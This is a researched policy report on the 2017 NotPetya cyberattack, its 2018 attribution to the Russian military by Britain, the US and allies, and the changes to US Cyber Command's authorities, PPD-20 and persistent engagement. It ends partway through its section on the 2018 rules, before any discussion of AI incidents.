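# The 2018 attribution of NotPetya to the Russian military, the growth of US military cyber authority, and what it suggests for AI incidents

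## Who could order US military cyber operations before 2018

NotPetya was malicious software that spread out of Ukraine in June 2017 and cost companies around the world billions of dollars. In February 2018, Britain, the United States and several allies publicly blamed the Russian military for it. Within months, US Cyber Command, which conducts the American military's operations in computer networks, had a new doctrine and looser rules for attacking foreign systems. The timing suggests that the attribution led to these changes. Testing that, and judging whether an AI incident blamed on a foreign military would have similar effects, requires knowing who could order such operations before 2018 and who could block or delay them.

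The president had to approve any operation likely to have serious consequences. The military could approve lesser ones, but only after consulting civilian departments and the intelligence agencies. A long-running legal dispute made secret operations even harder.

### A command that shares its leader with the NSA

In 2008 intruders got into the Defense Department's networks, including classified ones, and Defense Secretary Robert Gates took it as a warning, according to U.S. Cyber Command (2020). On 23 June 2009 he signed a memorandum ordering Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear forces, to set up a subordinate command for cyberspace (Department of Defense, *Establishment of a Subordinate Unified U.S. Cyber Command Under U.S. Strategic Command*, 2009). Strategic Command's two existing cyber organizations, one that defended military networks and one that planned attacks,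 merged into Cyber Command on 21 May 2010 (U.S. Cyber Command, *Our History*). Gates's memorandum stated that it did not expand Strategic Command's existing authorities, so Cyber Command began with no new powers.

The Department of Defense's *U.S. Cyber Command Fact Sheet* (2010) describes the command's mission as running and defending military networks and, "when directed", conducting "full-spectrum" operations in cyberspace. The command could therefore prepare an attack, but it needed an order from above to launch one. By May 2018 it had 133 teams and more than 6,200 people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2018). Some teams countered foreign hackers, some supported other military commands and some guarded the Pentagon's systems.

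Gates also proposed that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, should command the new organization. The NSA is part of the Defense Department and shares a base with Cyber Command at Fort Meade, Maryland. Lawfare's *Decoding the 2017 NDAA's Provisions on DoD Cyber Operations*, by former Pentagon officials Charley Snyder and Michael Sulmeyer, explains that the young command needed the NSA's talent and that a single leader would push the agency to share its most sensitive intelligence on threats in real time. Some people worried even then that the combined job gave one person too much power and would tilt Cyber Command toward offense.

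The arrangement also left one officer to weigh two conflicting interests. An intelligence agency that has broken into a foreign network wants to stay there and collect information. A military unit may want to use the same access to shut the network down, which usually reveals the access. Snyder and Sulmeyer report that some officials valued the shared leadership because one person could settle such conflicts.

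### Military operation, intelligence or covert action

US law sorts secret activity abroad into categories that determine who must approve it and which members of Congress hear about it. Title 10 of the US Code governs the armed forces. Orders for a military operation pass from the president and the defense secretary down the chain of command, and the Armed Services Committees oversee the operation. Title 50 covers intelligence, which the Intelligence Committees oversee. It also covers covert action, which *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* defines as activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while keeping the US role hidden.

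Covert action has the most demanding approval process. The president must sign a written "finding" that the action is necessary, and the finding must go to the Intelligence Committees. In *The Domestic Legal Framework for US Military Cyber Operations*, the legal scholar Robert Chesney traces the requirement to a 1974 law meant to stop presidents from claiming ignorance of secret programs. Having to sign gives presidents a reason to screen out bad ideas, and successive administrations built a system of interagency review that comes before the signature. An executive order assigns covert action to the CIA by default, so the president must make a further decision before the military can carry it out.

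The definition of covert action excludes, among other things, "traditional" military activities and activities whose main purpose is to acquire intelligence. Suppose a Cyber Command team wants to break into a server in a neutral country, watch it for three months, and then wipe the tools that a hostile spy service keeps there. While the team only watches, the work can count as intelligence collection. Once the team starts deleting the tools, that exception no longer applies, and the operation is covert action unless it is a traditional military activity.

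Lawyers disagreed about whether hacking counted as a "traditional" military activity, and Chesney describes two schools. One took the word at face value and asked whether hacking resembled anything armies had long done. The other relied on a compromise between Congress and the George H. W. Bush administration. Under that compromise, an operation qualified if service members commanded it and carried it out, and if hostilities were either under way or being planned for with the approval of the president or defense secretary. This second test was easy to meet in the war against the Islamic State. It is much harder to meet for the server in a neutral country, because the rivalry with the hostile service may never come near open hostilities.

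Congress tried to settle the matter in December 2011, but the dispute continued. The lawmakers who negotiated that year's defense bill wrote in their report that the military sometimes needed to conduct offensive cyber operations without acknowledging them. The statute was vaguer. It provided that the Pentagon could conduct offensive operations "upon direction by the President", under the same legal regimes as operations with conventional weapons. As Chesney points out, it did not name the covert action problem, and the phrase about the president could mean approval case by case or approval in general.

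According to lawmakers who returned to the question in 2018, its practical effect was severe. They complained that outside areas of active hostilities, the Pentagon could propose only operations that it was willing to run openly, from computers traceable to the United States. They accused the executive branch of having "squandered years" in deliberation. They were arguing for their own bill, which became the 2018 statute that placed military cyber operations among traditional military activities. But Chesney, who was not promoting a bill, also calls the question a significant source of friction in approving operations.

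### How PPD-20 worked

The statutes did not specify how the executive branch should decide on an operation. President Barack Obama set out a process in October 2012 in Presidential Policy Directive 20, or PPD-20. The directive was secret until Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked it and *The Guardian* published it on 7 June 2013, as EPIC's *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity* recounts. The full text, the White House's *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, lets readers follow an operation through that process.

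Planners first classified what they wanted to do. Protecting a network with its owner's consent was "network defense", which the directive did not cover. Secretly copying data was "cyber collection", which mostly stayed under existing rules. The directive mainly governed operations meant to manipulate, disrupt, degrade or destroy computers or data outside the US government's own networks. It called these operations defensive if they were meant to counter an imminent threat, an ongoing attack or other malicious activity, and offensive otherwise. Wiping the neutral server could be either, depending on the reason. Most of the process did not apply to covert action, which had its own process, or to cyber operations that formed part of a military action the president had already approved and the agencies had already coordinated.

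Planners then had to make "all reasonable efforts" to identify the adversary, the owner and location of the systems involved, and the people the operation might affect. They also had to get consent from any country where they expected effects or whose territory hosted the American computers in use. The White House text allowed exceptions for military action the president had approved, for self-defense (with notice to the country afterwards), and for cases where the president decided, on a senior committee's recommendation, that the need was great enough.

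Then the other departments had their say. The operating agency had to coordinate with the departments of State, Justice and Homeland Security, with the intelligence agencies, and with whichever agencies looked after the industries at risk. It also had to consult the State Department and the chief of station, the senior American intelligence officer, in each country concerned. The directive listed what policymakers should weigh:

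- the threat, and the benefit of the operation compared with other ways of meeting it
- the risks, including retaliation, lost intelligence, damage to foreign relations and the setting of unwelcome precedents
- how intrusive and how effective the method was
- where the effects would fall, and on whom
- whether to notify or seek consent from owners and host countries
- legal authority and the civil liberties of Americans

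A department that objected could take its case through four levels of review. The first was a new Cyber Operations Policy Working Group, run by the White House's national security staff. Above it were an interagency policy committee, the Deputies Committee of second-ranking officials, and the Principals Committee of cabinet members. The White House text gave no department a formal veto, but the State Department or the CIA could refuse to agree and send the question upward. The delay can stop a mission that depends on a short-lived opening, just as a veto would.

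The president had to personally approve any operation "reasonably likely to result in significant consequences". The directive defined these as loss of life, significant retaliation against the United States, significant damage to property, serious harm to foreign policy or serious economic impact. The rule even covered spying that might have such consequences. However, the head of the department that wanted to run the operation judged whether such consequences were likely. Operations with effects inside the United States also went to the president.

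In an emergency, the defense secretary could act without prior presidential approval if there was no time to get it, but only in self-defense against imminent loss of life or grave damage to government functions, critical infrastructure or military missions. The action had to be nonlethal, limited to what the threat required and unlikely to have significant consequences of its own. For slower, persistent hacking, the directive ordered agencies to write response procedures for the president to approve, which also had to be limited to the minimum action that would work. The directive did not provide for continuous contact with adversaries in their own networks, an approach Cyber Command adopted in 2018.

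The Congressional Research Service cites former officials who described PPD-20 as requiring interagency approval for significant cyber operations, which is a stronger requirement than the coordination described in its text. Chesney (2018), in *The 2018 DOD Cyber Strategy*, notes wide reporting that the vetting applied to intrusions into systems in third countries where no fighting was going on. The neutral server discussed earlier is an example, and such cases are common because hackers routinely work through other people's machines.

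WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded 'operational success,' Federal CISO says* reports that critics thought the process needlessly delayed offensive operations, while advocates valued it as a way to account for an attack's repercussions. Delay matters because access to a foreign system can take a long time to build, as the directive acknowledged, and can be lost in a day if the owner updates the software or notices the intruder. If a committee takes two weeks to meet, the operation it is reviewing may no longer be possible.

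The advocates argue that a mistake can harm others besides Cyber Command. If the neutral server belongs to a hospital in an allied country, the State Department has to answer for the damage. If the NSA was reading the same server, it loses that intelligence. And if the hostile service takes the wiping as an attack and retaliates, the victims may be American companies unaware of the operation. Cyber Command understands its own mission better than these other interests, which is a good reason to include their representatives in the decision. The escalation worry is the most contested of the three. When President Donald Trump replaced the directive in August 2018 with a classified memorandum, NSPM-13, Borghard and Lonergan (2018) suggested in *What Do the Trump Administration’s Changes to PPD-20 Mean* that this worry "might be overblown".

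### From subordinate to full combatant command

Cyber Command began under Strategic Command, a unified combatant command. Such commands control forces from several military services and answer to the defense secretary. Cyber Command rose to the same level while PPD-20 was still in force.

The effort to elevate Cyber Command was under way thirteen months before NotPetya spread. On 26 May 2016, a bipartisan group of senators, including Armed Services Committee chairman John McCain, offered an amendment to create a unified command for cyber forces (Congressional Record, 2016). By November, when Nextgov's *NDAA elevates Cyber Command* (2016) reported on the final text of the annual defense bill, the Pentagon, the White House and military and intelligence officials had all argued for the move. Obama signed the bill on 23 December 2016.

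In his *Statement on Signing the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2017*, Obama (2016) supported elevating Cyber Command to a unified combatant command but objected that Congress should leave such decisions to the executive branch. He also wanted separate leaders for Cyber Command and the NSA, arguing that the command had matured. The act barred the defense secretary from ending the shared leadership unless he and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff certified that the split posed no unacceptable risk to Cyber Command's effectiveness. McCain had gone further, and C4ISRNET's *Congress set to elevate CYBERCOM to unified combatant command* (2016) quotes his threat to oppose any nominee for NSA director who was not also the nominee for Cyber Command.

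The Trump administration inherited the task of elevating Cyber Command to a unified combatant command. In April 2017, two months before NotPetya, the head of Strategic Command told a Senate panel that he and Admiral Michael Rogers, who then led both Cyber Command and the NSA, had already submitted a plan, according to FCW's *Trump elevates CyberCom to combatant command status* (2017). Trump signed the order on 15 August (Federal Register, *Elevation of U.S. Cyber Command to a Unified Combatant Command*, 2017) and announced it on 18 August. His *Statement on the Elevation of United States Cyber Command* (2017) said the change would help deter adversaries and speed up urgent operations, but did not mention NotPetya or Russia. Cyber Command became the tenth unified combatant command on 4 May 2018, and General Paul Nakasone replaced Rogers in both posts (Garamone, *Cybercom Now a Combatant Command,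 Nakasone Replaces Rogers*). Trump had ordered another review of the shared leadership along with the elevation, and the arrangement was kept.

The promotion changed the approval of operations less than the title suggests. It removed Strategic Command from the chain between Cyber Command and the defense secretary, a step that Snyder and Sulmeyer, writing for Lawfare, called "largely symbolic" because Cyber Command already had a good deal of autonomy. They considered the law's other provisions more substantive. These gave Cyber Command a role in budgets, training and equipment requirements that the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines usually handle.

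The 2016 law had put cyber operations under the regional commander concerned unless the president or defense secretary directed otherwise. The amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Unified combatant command for cyber operations* shows that Congress deleted this provision on 12 December 2017. That was after NotPetya and before the public accusation against Russia. Cyber Command was then better placed to command operations, but it still needed the same approvals because PPD-20 remained in force throughout.

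### What attribution means

Attribution is a judgment about who carried out or ordered an attack, and it can be technical, political or legal. Technical attribution links an intrusion to a set of operators through evidence such as reused code, the servers they controlled and their working habits. Security companies and governments both do this, with varying confidence. Political attribution is a government's decision to hold a particular state responsible and, usually, to announce it. That decision depends on alliances, timing and the wish to protect sources as well as on the evidence. Legal attribution is a judgment about whether the act counts as the state's own. Under international law, it does if an organ of the state, such as its military, carried out the act, or if private hackers acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. A criminal case against individual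 officers is separate and has a stricter standard of proof. PPD-20 required reasonable efforts to identify the adversary before an operation, but the White House text set no level of certainty and did not require the government to accuse anyone in public first.

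## The June 2017 attack and the joint attribution of February 2018

The attack began on 27 June 2017, the day before Ukraine's Constitution Day. Computers at Ukrainian banks, power companies and airports stopped working, and many displayed a demand for payment in Bitcoin. NotPetya disabled computers in about 60 countries, according to DW's *UK, US blame Russia for 'NotPetya' cyberattack* (2018). Ukraine's security service accused Russia in July. Britain and the United States did the same on 15 February 2018, 233 days after the attack. They published almost none of their evidence, and American prosecutors did not release much more until October 2020.

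### How NotPetya spread and destroyed data

The attackers spread the malware through M.E.Doc, a program that Ukrainian businesses use to prepare their taxes. Companies that worked with the Ukrainian government could choose between only two such programs, as Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp explain in *MACI NotPetya* (2023). The attackers broke into a server that distributed M.E.Doc's updates, and customers' computers then installed the malware automatically, according to Dark Reading's *CIA* (2018). Specialists call this a supply-chain attack because the intruder compromises one supplier to reach all of its customers. The standard security advice to install updates promptly was little help, because the update carried the malware.

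NotPetya copied itself from the first machine to others without anyone having to open a file or click a link. It did this partly with EternalBlue, a tool the NSA had built to exploit a flaw in how Windows computers share files. The agency had kept the flaw secret. Then a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained several NSA tools, including EternalBlue, and published them on 14 April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many organizations had not installed it. Many still had not done so even after 12 May, when the WannaCry ransomware spread around the world through the same flaw.

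NotPetya also stole passwords using Mimikatz, a freely available program that finds login details in a computer's memory. If an administrator had logged in to an infected machine, the malware could take those details and use them across the company's network. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), whose account appears in WiredGov's *Russian military ‘almost certainly’ responsible for destructive 2017 cyber attack* (2018), wrote that all the victim machines had lacked Microsoft's patches. That is probably too strong, because a patch closes a flaw in the software but does not stop an intruder who has a valid password. One unpatched computer could therefore endanger patched ones on the same network.

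NotPetya spread inside company networks and along the private connections between them, whereas WannaCry spread across the open internet. A firm in Denmark or New Jersey could catch NotPetya from an office or partner in Ukraine, even if none of the firm's staff outside Ukraine had heard of M.E.Doc.

The malware then encrypted the victim's data and in some cases overwrote the master boot record, the part of a disk that a computer needs to start. Researchers first took the attack for extortion because the code resembled Petya, a ransomware program from 2016, and the screen displayed a ransom note. But extortionists have to be able to return the data, or victims stop paying. The attackers told every victim to pay into the same Bitcoin wallet and gave them no identification number, so they could not have known whose files to unlock. Their email provider soon closed the account they used to receive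 confirmations of payment. Careless criminals might have made those mistakes, but the NCSC also found no means of recovering the data, which is stronger evidence that NotPetya was a wiper, a program that destroys data.

The design therefore suggested that the attacker wanted to do damage, mainly in Ukraine, and to pass for a criminal, but it did not show who the attacker was. The leaked exploit EternalBlue had been public for ten weeks, and Mimikatz for longer. WannaCry, which the United States blamed on North Korea, had shown that other states could use EternalBlue.

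### What the attack cost

The shipping company Maersk estimated its cost at up to $300 million, much of it for replacing tens of thousands of computers and servers (Meyer 2018, *Russia Blamed for ‘Costliest Cyberattack in History’*). The attack disrupted loading and unloading at 76 of Maersk's ports, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Danish shipping giant hit by Russian military intelligence agency (GRU)-connected NotPetya malware*. Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp put the cost to the drug maker Merck at up to $670 million, which its insurers refused to pay, arguing that NotPetya was a warlike act. Reckitt Benckiser, a British maker of household goods, had trouble manufacturing and shipping its products for up to two months, according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Blames Russia For 'Destructive' 2017 Cyberattack, Vows 'Consequences'*. Other victims included FedEx's European subsidiary TNT,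 the French building-materials group Saint-Gobain, the food company Mondelēz and Rosneft, Russia's largest oil producer.

The attack also disrupted medical care. Heritage Valley, a health system in western Pennsylvania with two hospitals and dozens of smaller sites, lost the use of its cardiology, radiology and surgery computers for about a week and its administrative computers for almost a month. Staff could not open patient histories or laboratory records. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive* describes this as a threat to public health. Together, Heritage Valley, TNT and a large American drug manufacturer lost nearly $1 billion.

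Estimates of the worldwide total are much less certain. In February 2018, journalists and analysts still put it at a little over $1 billion, while the White House referred to "billions of dollars in damage". Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp attribute the best-known figure, more than $10 billion, to the White House. They cite a Treasury press release that, like the White House statement, gives only "billions" and no calculation. Maersk's cost and those of the Justice Department's three victims add up to about $1.3 billion, so a total of $10 billion would require very large losses at organizations that never published theirs. That is possible, since most private companies and government offices do not report such costs, but the number is best taken as an official order of magnitude.

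Sources disagree about what Ukraine's 80% share measures. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* cites ESET, a Slovak security company, for the claim that the malware did 80% of its damage in Ukraine. *NotPetya (2017)*, from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defense center in Estonia, gives 80% as Ukraine's share of the affected systems. The second version is much more plausible, because security companies can count infected machines more easily than they can estimate financial losses. *Responding to “the Most Destructive and Costly Cyberattack in History”* (2018), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, reported that NotPetya disabled 10% of the computers in Ukraine and cost the country 0.5% of its GDP. Ukraine's GDP was then somewhat more than $100 billion a year, so the loss was a little over half a billion dollars. If the worldwide total was anywhere near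 $10 billion, most of the financial loss occurred outside Ukraine, even though most of the infected machines were there.

### How suspicion became a government finding

Security researchers suspected Russia almost at once, because they thought they recognized the attackers. On 3 July 2017, six days after the attack, ESET's Anton Cherepanov published an analysis linking NotPetya to a group that had used a destructive program called KillDisk in Ukraine. KillDisk had wiped data at a media company there in 2015 and had been found in the networks of the state railway and Kyiv's main airport. Security companies called the group TeleBots, Sandworm and other names, and connected it to the power cuts that hackers caused in Ukraine in December 2015 and December 2016. Ukraine's security service also blamed Russia that July, and attributed NotPetya to the hackers behind the 2016 power cut.

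Ukraine had been fighting Moscow-backed separatists since 2014 and had strong reasons to accuse Russia, so its accusation alone would have been weak evidence. Independent companies reached the same conclusion, which made the accusation more credible. Comparing code, methods and targets, as the companies did, can show that one group carried out several attacks. A group that spends years attacking Ukraine probably serves Russian interests, but such comparisons cannot easily show whether its members are soldiers, contractors or volunteers. Intelligence agencies can find that out by intercepting messages or recruiting informants.

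In November 2017 the CIA concluded that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, was responsible. *The Washington Post* disclosed this in January 2018, citing unnamed officials who described a classified report. According to TechTarget's *CIA attributes NotPetya attacks to Russian spy agency*, the CIA found that the hackers worked for a GRU unit called the Main Center for Special Technology, or GTsST. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the agency had "high confidence" in its conclusion. The CIA's report remained secret, so the public knew its findings only through press accounts of what officials said.

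The official accusation came about three months after the CIA reached its conclusion. One security executive told TechTarget that three months was not very long for an attribution of this kind, and another thought the CIA had kept quiet to protect its sources and methods. Britain had also coordinated its announcement with the United States and other countries, some of which would make their own, according to a Reuters report cited by The Washington Times. The date was convenient for this coordination because NATO's defense ministers were meeting in Brussels and the Munich Security Conference, an annual gathering of leaders and defense officials, was about to open.

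The US government had generally avoided such announcements. Axios counted only three foreign hacking campaigns that President Obama had publicly attributed, and explained that naming a culprit carried diplomatic risk and seemed to require a response. The Trump administration had blamed North Korea for WannaCry only weeks before. Britain publicly named the culprit before the United States did for both WannaCry and NotPetya.

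### What each government said

The British statement came first, on 15 February. In the UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*, the minister Lord Ahmad blamed "the Russian Government, specifically the Russian military". According to its note for journalists, the NCSC's intelligence assessment was that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible. "Given the high confidence assessment and the broader context", ministers then made the further, political judgment that the Kremlin was responsible.

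The White House followed within hours with a four-sentence statement. It said that "the Russian military launched the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history" and called the attack part of the Kremlin's effort to destabilize Ukraine. It used no word such as "probably" or "assesses", and did not name the agency that had reached this conclusion. It ended by promising "international consequences".

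The other members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, were more careful. Canada's signals intelligence agency, CSE (2018), assessed that "actors in Russia were responsible for developing NotPetya". With that wording, CSE did not accuse the Russian state or its military. The phrase could also describe a criminal gang, or a programmer who wrote the malware for someone else to use. CSE also condemned the use of cyberspace for "criminal activities". IT World Canada's *UK says Russian military to blame for NotPetya malware* called the Canadian position "more nuanced" at the time.

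The Australian Government (2018) blamed "Russian state sponsored actors", relying on its own intelligence agencies and on consultation with the United States and Britain. New Zealand made no finding. In *New Zealand joins international condemnation of NotPetya cyber-attack*, the head of the GCSB, its signals intelligence agency, said that its partners had attributed the attack to the Russian government, and he supported them for "calling out" such behavior. He also called their intelligence "credible", according to RNZ's *GCSB condemns major cyber attack* (2018).

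Denmark, home of Maersk, used the strongest language. Its defense minister, Claus Hjort Frederiksen, said at the NATO meeting that Danish, British and other intelligence agencies had uncovered Russia's responsibility, and that the attack should "be compared with a military attack", according to Fox News' *US, UK blame Russia for 2017 'NotPetya' cyberattack* (2018). The Baltic Times' *Estonia condemns Russia's cyberattack against Ukraine* (2018) reported that Estonia's foreign minister condemned Russia and called on it to follow international law.

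| Government | Date in February 2018 | Whom it blamed | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 15 | "the Russian Government, specifically the Russian military" | NCSC assessment: "almost certainly", "high confidence" |
| United States | 15 | "the Russian military" | None given |
| Canada | 15 | "actors in Russia" | CSE's own assessment |
| Denmark | 15 | Russia | Danish, British and other intelligence |
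| Estonia | 15 | Russia | None given |
| Australia | 16 | "Russian state sponsored actors" | Australian intelligence, with US and British consultation |
| New Zealand | 16 | "the Russian Government", as its partners' finding | Partners' intelligence |

Many reports obscured these differences. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Eyes Nations United in Blaming Russia for NotPetya* reported that all the statements blamed the Russian military, but only the British and American ones did. ICDS wrote that the Five Eyes and Denmark had attributed the attack to the GRU, though none of the Five Eyes statements mentioned the GRU by name.

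The wording matters for legal attribution because an attack by the Russian military is an act of the Russian state, while "state sponsored" leaves open how much control Russia had over the attackers. None of the governments explained its wording. Canada and Australia may have seen less of the intelligence than Britain, or seen the same reports and preferred to make a weaker claim.

Counts of the coalition's members vary for the same reason. Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp list the Five Eyes and Ukraine as having attributed the attack, and Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania as having blamed Russia in official statements. They list Norway, Sweden, Finland and Latvia only as having expressed concern or support. Latvia's foreign ministry, for example, tweeted that it was "deeply concerned" about the British and American findings. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, keeps a tracker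 of state cyberattacks, and its *NotPetya* entry leaves out Canada and New Zealand. That omission is defensible given the wording of the two countries' statements. France appears on neither list, although the French company Saint-Gobain was among the victims.

On 15 and 16 February, Britain, the United States, Denmark and Australia announced their own conclusions that the Russian state was behind the attack or had sponsored it. The other governments condemned the attack, supported the accusation or did not go as far as accusing the state. The effort was still unusually broad, and Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp quote a description of it as the largest coordinated attribution of its kind up to that time.

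No government called NotPetya an armed attack or an illegal use of force, although the British defense secretary, Gavin Williamson, spoke of "a new era of warfare" and Frederiksen made his military comparison. Lawyers were already debating whether the damage was serious enough to count as a use of force, which would have widened the range of lawful responses. ICDS cited the legal scholar Michael Schmitt for the more modest position that destroying data had violated the sovereignty of Ukraine and other countries, so they could take proportionate countermeasures to make Russia stop. Britain accused Russia of "disregard for Ukrainian sovereignty" but did not claim any legal right to respond.

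### When governments named the GRU

The statements on NotPetya that Western governments published in February 2018 did not name the GRU, although almost everyone now says those governments blamed it then. The phrase "the Russian military" includes the GRU, which is part of the Russian armed forces, but it also covers other units.

Britain named the GRU in writing in October 2018. The UK government's *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks* lists NotPetya among the hacking operations "previously attributed" and says Britain had "attributed this attack to the GRU in February 2018". Lord Ahmad's statement was less specific. Officials may have said more in private than they put in the text. On 15 February, Ashmore's *Gavin Williamson accuses Russia of 'ripping up rule book' with cyber attacks* reported that the Foreign Office had traced the attack to the GRU. Britain's public language still stayed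 general for months. In April 2018 the director of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, blamed NotPetya on "the Russian Government" in his first public speech in the job, according to GCHQ's transcript, *Speech at CyberUK18* (2018).

The United States came close to naming the GRU on 15 March 2018, when it announced sanctions. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Cyber Actors for Interference with the 2016 U.S. Elections* stated that "the Russian military, of which the GRU is a part," was directly responsible for NotPetya. Because the sentence appears in the entry on the GRU, a reader naturally concludes that the GRU did it. Axios' *Treasury Dept. sanctions Russian cyberactors for election meddling* (2018) reported that the Treasury held the GRU "directly responsible", but the Treasury had blamed the military and noted that the GRU belonged to it. The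 indictment of October 2020 removed the ambiguity.

Canada took even longer to accuse the Russian state. CSE's statement had referred to "actors in Russia". Two years later, the Government of Canada's *Canada condemns Russia's malicious cyber-activity targeting Georgia* (2020) blamed the GRU for attacks on Georgia and listed the use of NotPetya among other malicious activities "by Russia".

### The evidence, the confidence terms and the denial

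The governments published very little evidence in February 2018. The NCSC published the most, in a release that described the route through the accounting software, the leaked exploits and the fake ransom demand, and referred to "several indicators" of careful planning and technical skill. This evidence supports the view that a capable group set out to destroy data, but it does not point to the Russian military in particular, because other states and some criminals can plan carefully too. The White House statement contained no technical information. ICDS, which had no doubt that Russia was guilty, complained a week later that nobody had presented "hard evidence" in public.

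Britain explained how sure it was of its attribution, while the White House offered nothing comparable. British intelligence analysts use fixed phrases for probabilities, and "almost certainly" is at the top of the scale. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games*, from October 2020, defines it as a probability of 95% or more. "High confidence" describes how good the underlying information is. An analyst who thinks an event very likely on thin evidence would report a high probability with low confidence. For NotPetya, Britain claimed both a high probability and good evidence. Outsiders could not check the claim, but they knew what Britain would have to answer for if it turned out to be wrong.

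Russia denied the accusations, which Dmitry Peskov, President Putin's spokesman, called "unfounded and baseless" and part of a "Russophobic campaign". The Russian embassy in London said the British claim was "not backed by any evidence", according to TASS's *Russian embassy calls UK Foreign Office's accusations an attempt to demonize Russia* (2018). Russian officials had pointed out that Russian companies were among the victims. ICDS reports that the ambassador to London, Alexander Yakovenko, changed the subject by accusing other countries of ignoring Russia's proposals for a treaty on cybercrime.

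The argument about Russian victims is weak. NotPetya spread out of Ukraine through business connections, which many Russian companies had. An attacker who lost control of the malware, or did not care where it went, would have hit some of them. The embassy's complaint was harder to dismiss. The public case in February 2018 consisted of researchers' comparisons with earlier attacks, a leaked summary of a CIA report and the word of several governments. These agreed with one another, and Russia offered no other explanation that fitted the target, the timing and the resemblance to KillDisk. Readers who trusted the agencies had good reason to accept the conclusion, but others could not yet have verified that the Russian military was responsible.

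### Sanctions and the indictment

When a reporter asked what the promised "international consequences" would be, an American national security official replied, "We are not going to forecast our moves" (Government Executive's *White House Threatens ‘Consequences’ for 2017 Russian Cyberattack* (2018)). The first public consequences came 28 days after the White House statement, on 15 March 2018, when the Treasury sanctioned five organizations and 19 people. The sanctions froze any property they had under US jurisdiction and generally barred Americans from doing business with them.

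Little of this was new punishment for NotPetya. Three of the organizations and 13 of the people were on the list for the Internet Research Agency's campaign to influence the 2016 American election with fake social media accounts. The remaining entries were the GRU, the FSB (Russia's domestic security service) and six people connected to the GRU. The United States had already sanctioned both services and four of the six people in December 2016. The other two were senior GRU officials, Sergei Afanasyev and Grigoriy Molchanov. The Treasury listed them for acting for or on behalf of the GRU and did not accuse either of a part in NotPetya. The announcement had value as a public accusation, but it probably did little to further punish the people who wrote or released the malware.

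The European Union needed more time because it first had to build a legal basis for sanctions. On 16 April 2018 its member governments "firmly condemned" the malicious use of information technology, including NotPetya (Council of the EU, *Council Decision (CFSP) 2020/1127*, 2020). They created a sanctions regime for cyberattacks in May 2019 and first used it on 30 July 2020, more than three years after NotPetya. The July 2020 decision also covered WannaCry, a Chinese-linked spying campaign called Operation Cloud Hopper, and an attempted attack on the international chemical weapons watchdog. According to a law firm's summary, the EU sanctioned the GRU's GTsST, the unit that the CIA had reportedly identified in November 2017, for NotPetya and for the attacks on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016 (Alston & Bird, *EU Announces First Sanctions Under EU Cyber Sanctions Regime*).

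American prosecutors described the operation in detail in October 2020. A grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted six GRU officers on 15 October, and the Justice Department announced the charges four days later, as RFE/RL reported. All six belonged to Unit 74455, also known as the GTsST. The charges included conspiracy, computer hacking, wire fraud and identity theft. The indictment covers attacks from November 2015 to October 2019, among them the Ukrainian power cuts, an operation against Emmanuel Macron's party before the 2017 French election and the disruption of the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics.

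Four of the six are accused of writing parts of NotPetya: Yuriy Andrienko, Sergey Detistov, Pavel Frolov and Petr Pliskin. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Andrienko and Pliskin also worked on Olympic Destroyer, the malware used against the Olympics, and Frolov also worked on KillDisk. If that is right, Cherepanov and the other researchers were correct in July 2017 when they inferred from the code and the targets that the people behind KillDisk had made NotPetya.

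The indictment is much more specific than anything the governments released in 2018. It gives names, a unit number and particular acts, so Russia or an outside researcher could try to disprove a detail. The Justice Department thanked authorities in Ukraine, South Korea, New Zealand, Georgia and Britain, along with Google, Cisco, Facebook and Twitter, so some of the information probably came from outside the American intelligence agencies.

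An indictment is an accusation, made after a grand jury has heard only the prosecution and found enough evidence to bring charges. The Justice Department noted that the officers are presumed innocent, and its announcement does not explain how investigators learned who wrote which component. Prosecutors would have to show that at a trial, but a trial is unlikely because all six men are Russian nationals who lived in Russia. When the charges were announced, NSPM-13, the memorandum that loosened the rules for American cyber operations, had been in force for more than two years.

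## The new rules for military cyber operations in 2018

On 15 February 2018, the day Britain and the United States blamed Russia for NotPetya, Cyber Command circulated a one-page strategy at a conference at the National Defense University. Over the next seven months, four documents changed how the American military could operate in foreign networks: a longer version of that strategy in March, the annual defense act and the presidential memorandum NSPM-13 in August, and a Pentagon cyber strategy in September. The act removed a legal obstacle and approved operations against four named countries. NSPM-13 made the most important change, which was to who had to approve an operation. That change is also the hardest to describe, because the memorandum's text is classified.

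### Cyber Command's vision paper

The one-page paper called for "cyberspace superiority" and more "lethality" but explained little. According to the National Security Archive (2018), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, the paper was so short because officials reportedly disagreed about whether a military command should announce strategy or simply carry it out. Cyber Command released the full 12-page paper on 23 March. Chesney credits it to General Paul Nakasone, who became the best-known advocate of its ideas, but Admiral Michael Rogers still led the command at the time of the release, and Nakasone took over six weeks later.

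The paper introduced persistent engagement, the idea that Cyber Command should stay in constant contact with hostile hackers instead of waiting to respond to attacks. Its teams would work "as close as possible to the origin of adversary activity", which often means inside foreign networks. There they would learn what the hackers intended, expose their weaknesses and stop attacks before they reached American computers. The teams would also impose "tactical friction and strategic costs" on the hackers. A hacking unit that has to keep replacing lost servers and tools has less time for attacks.

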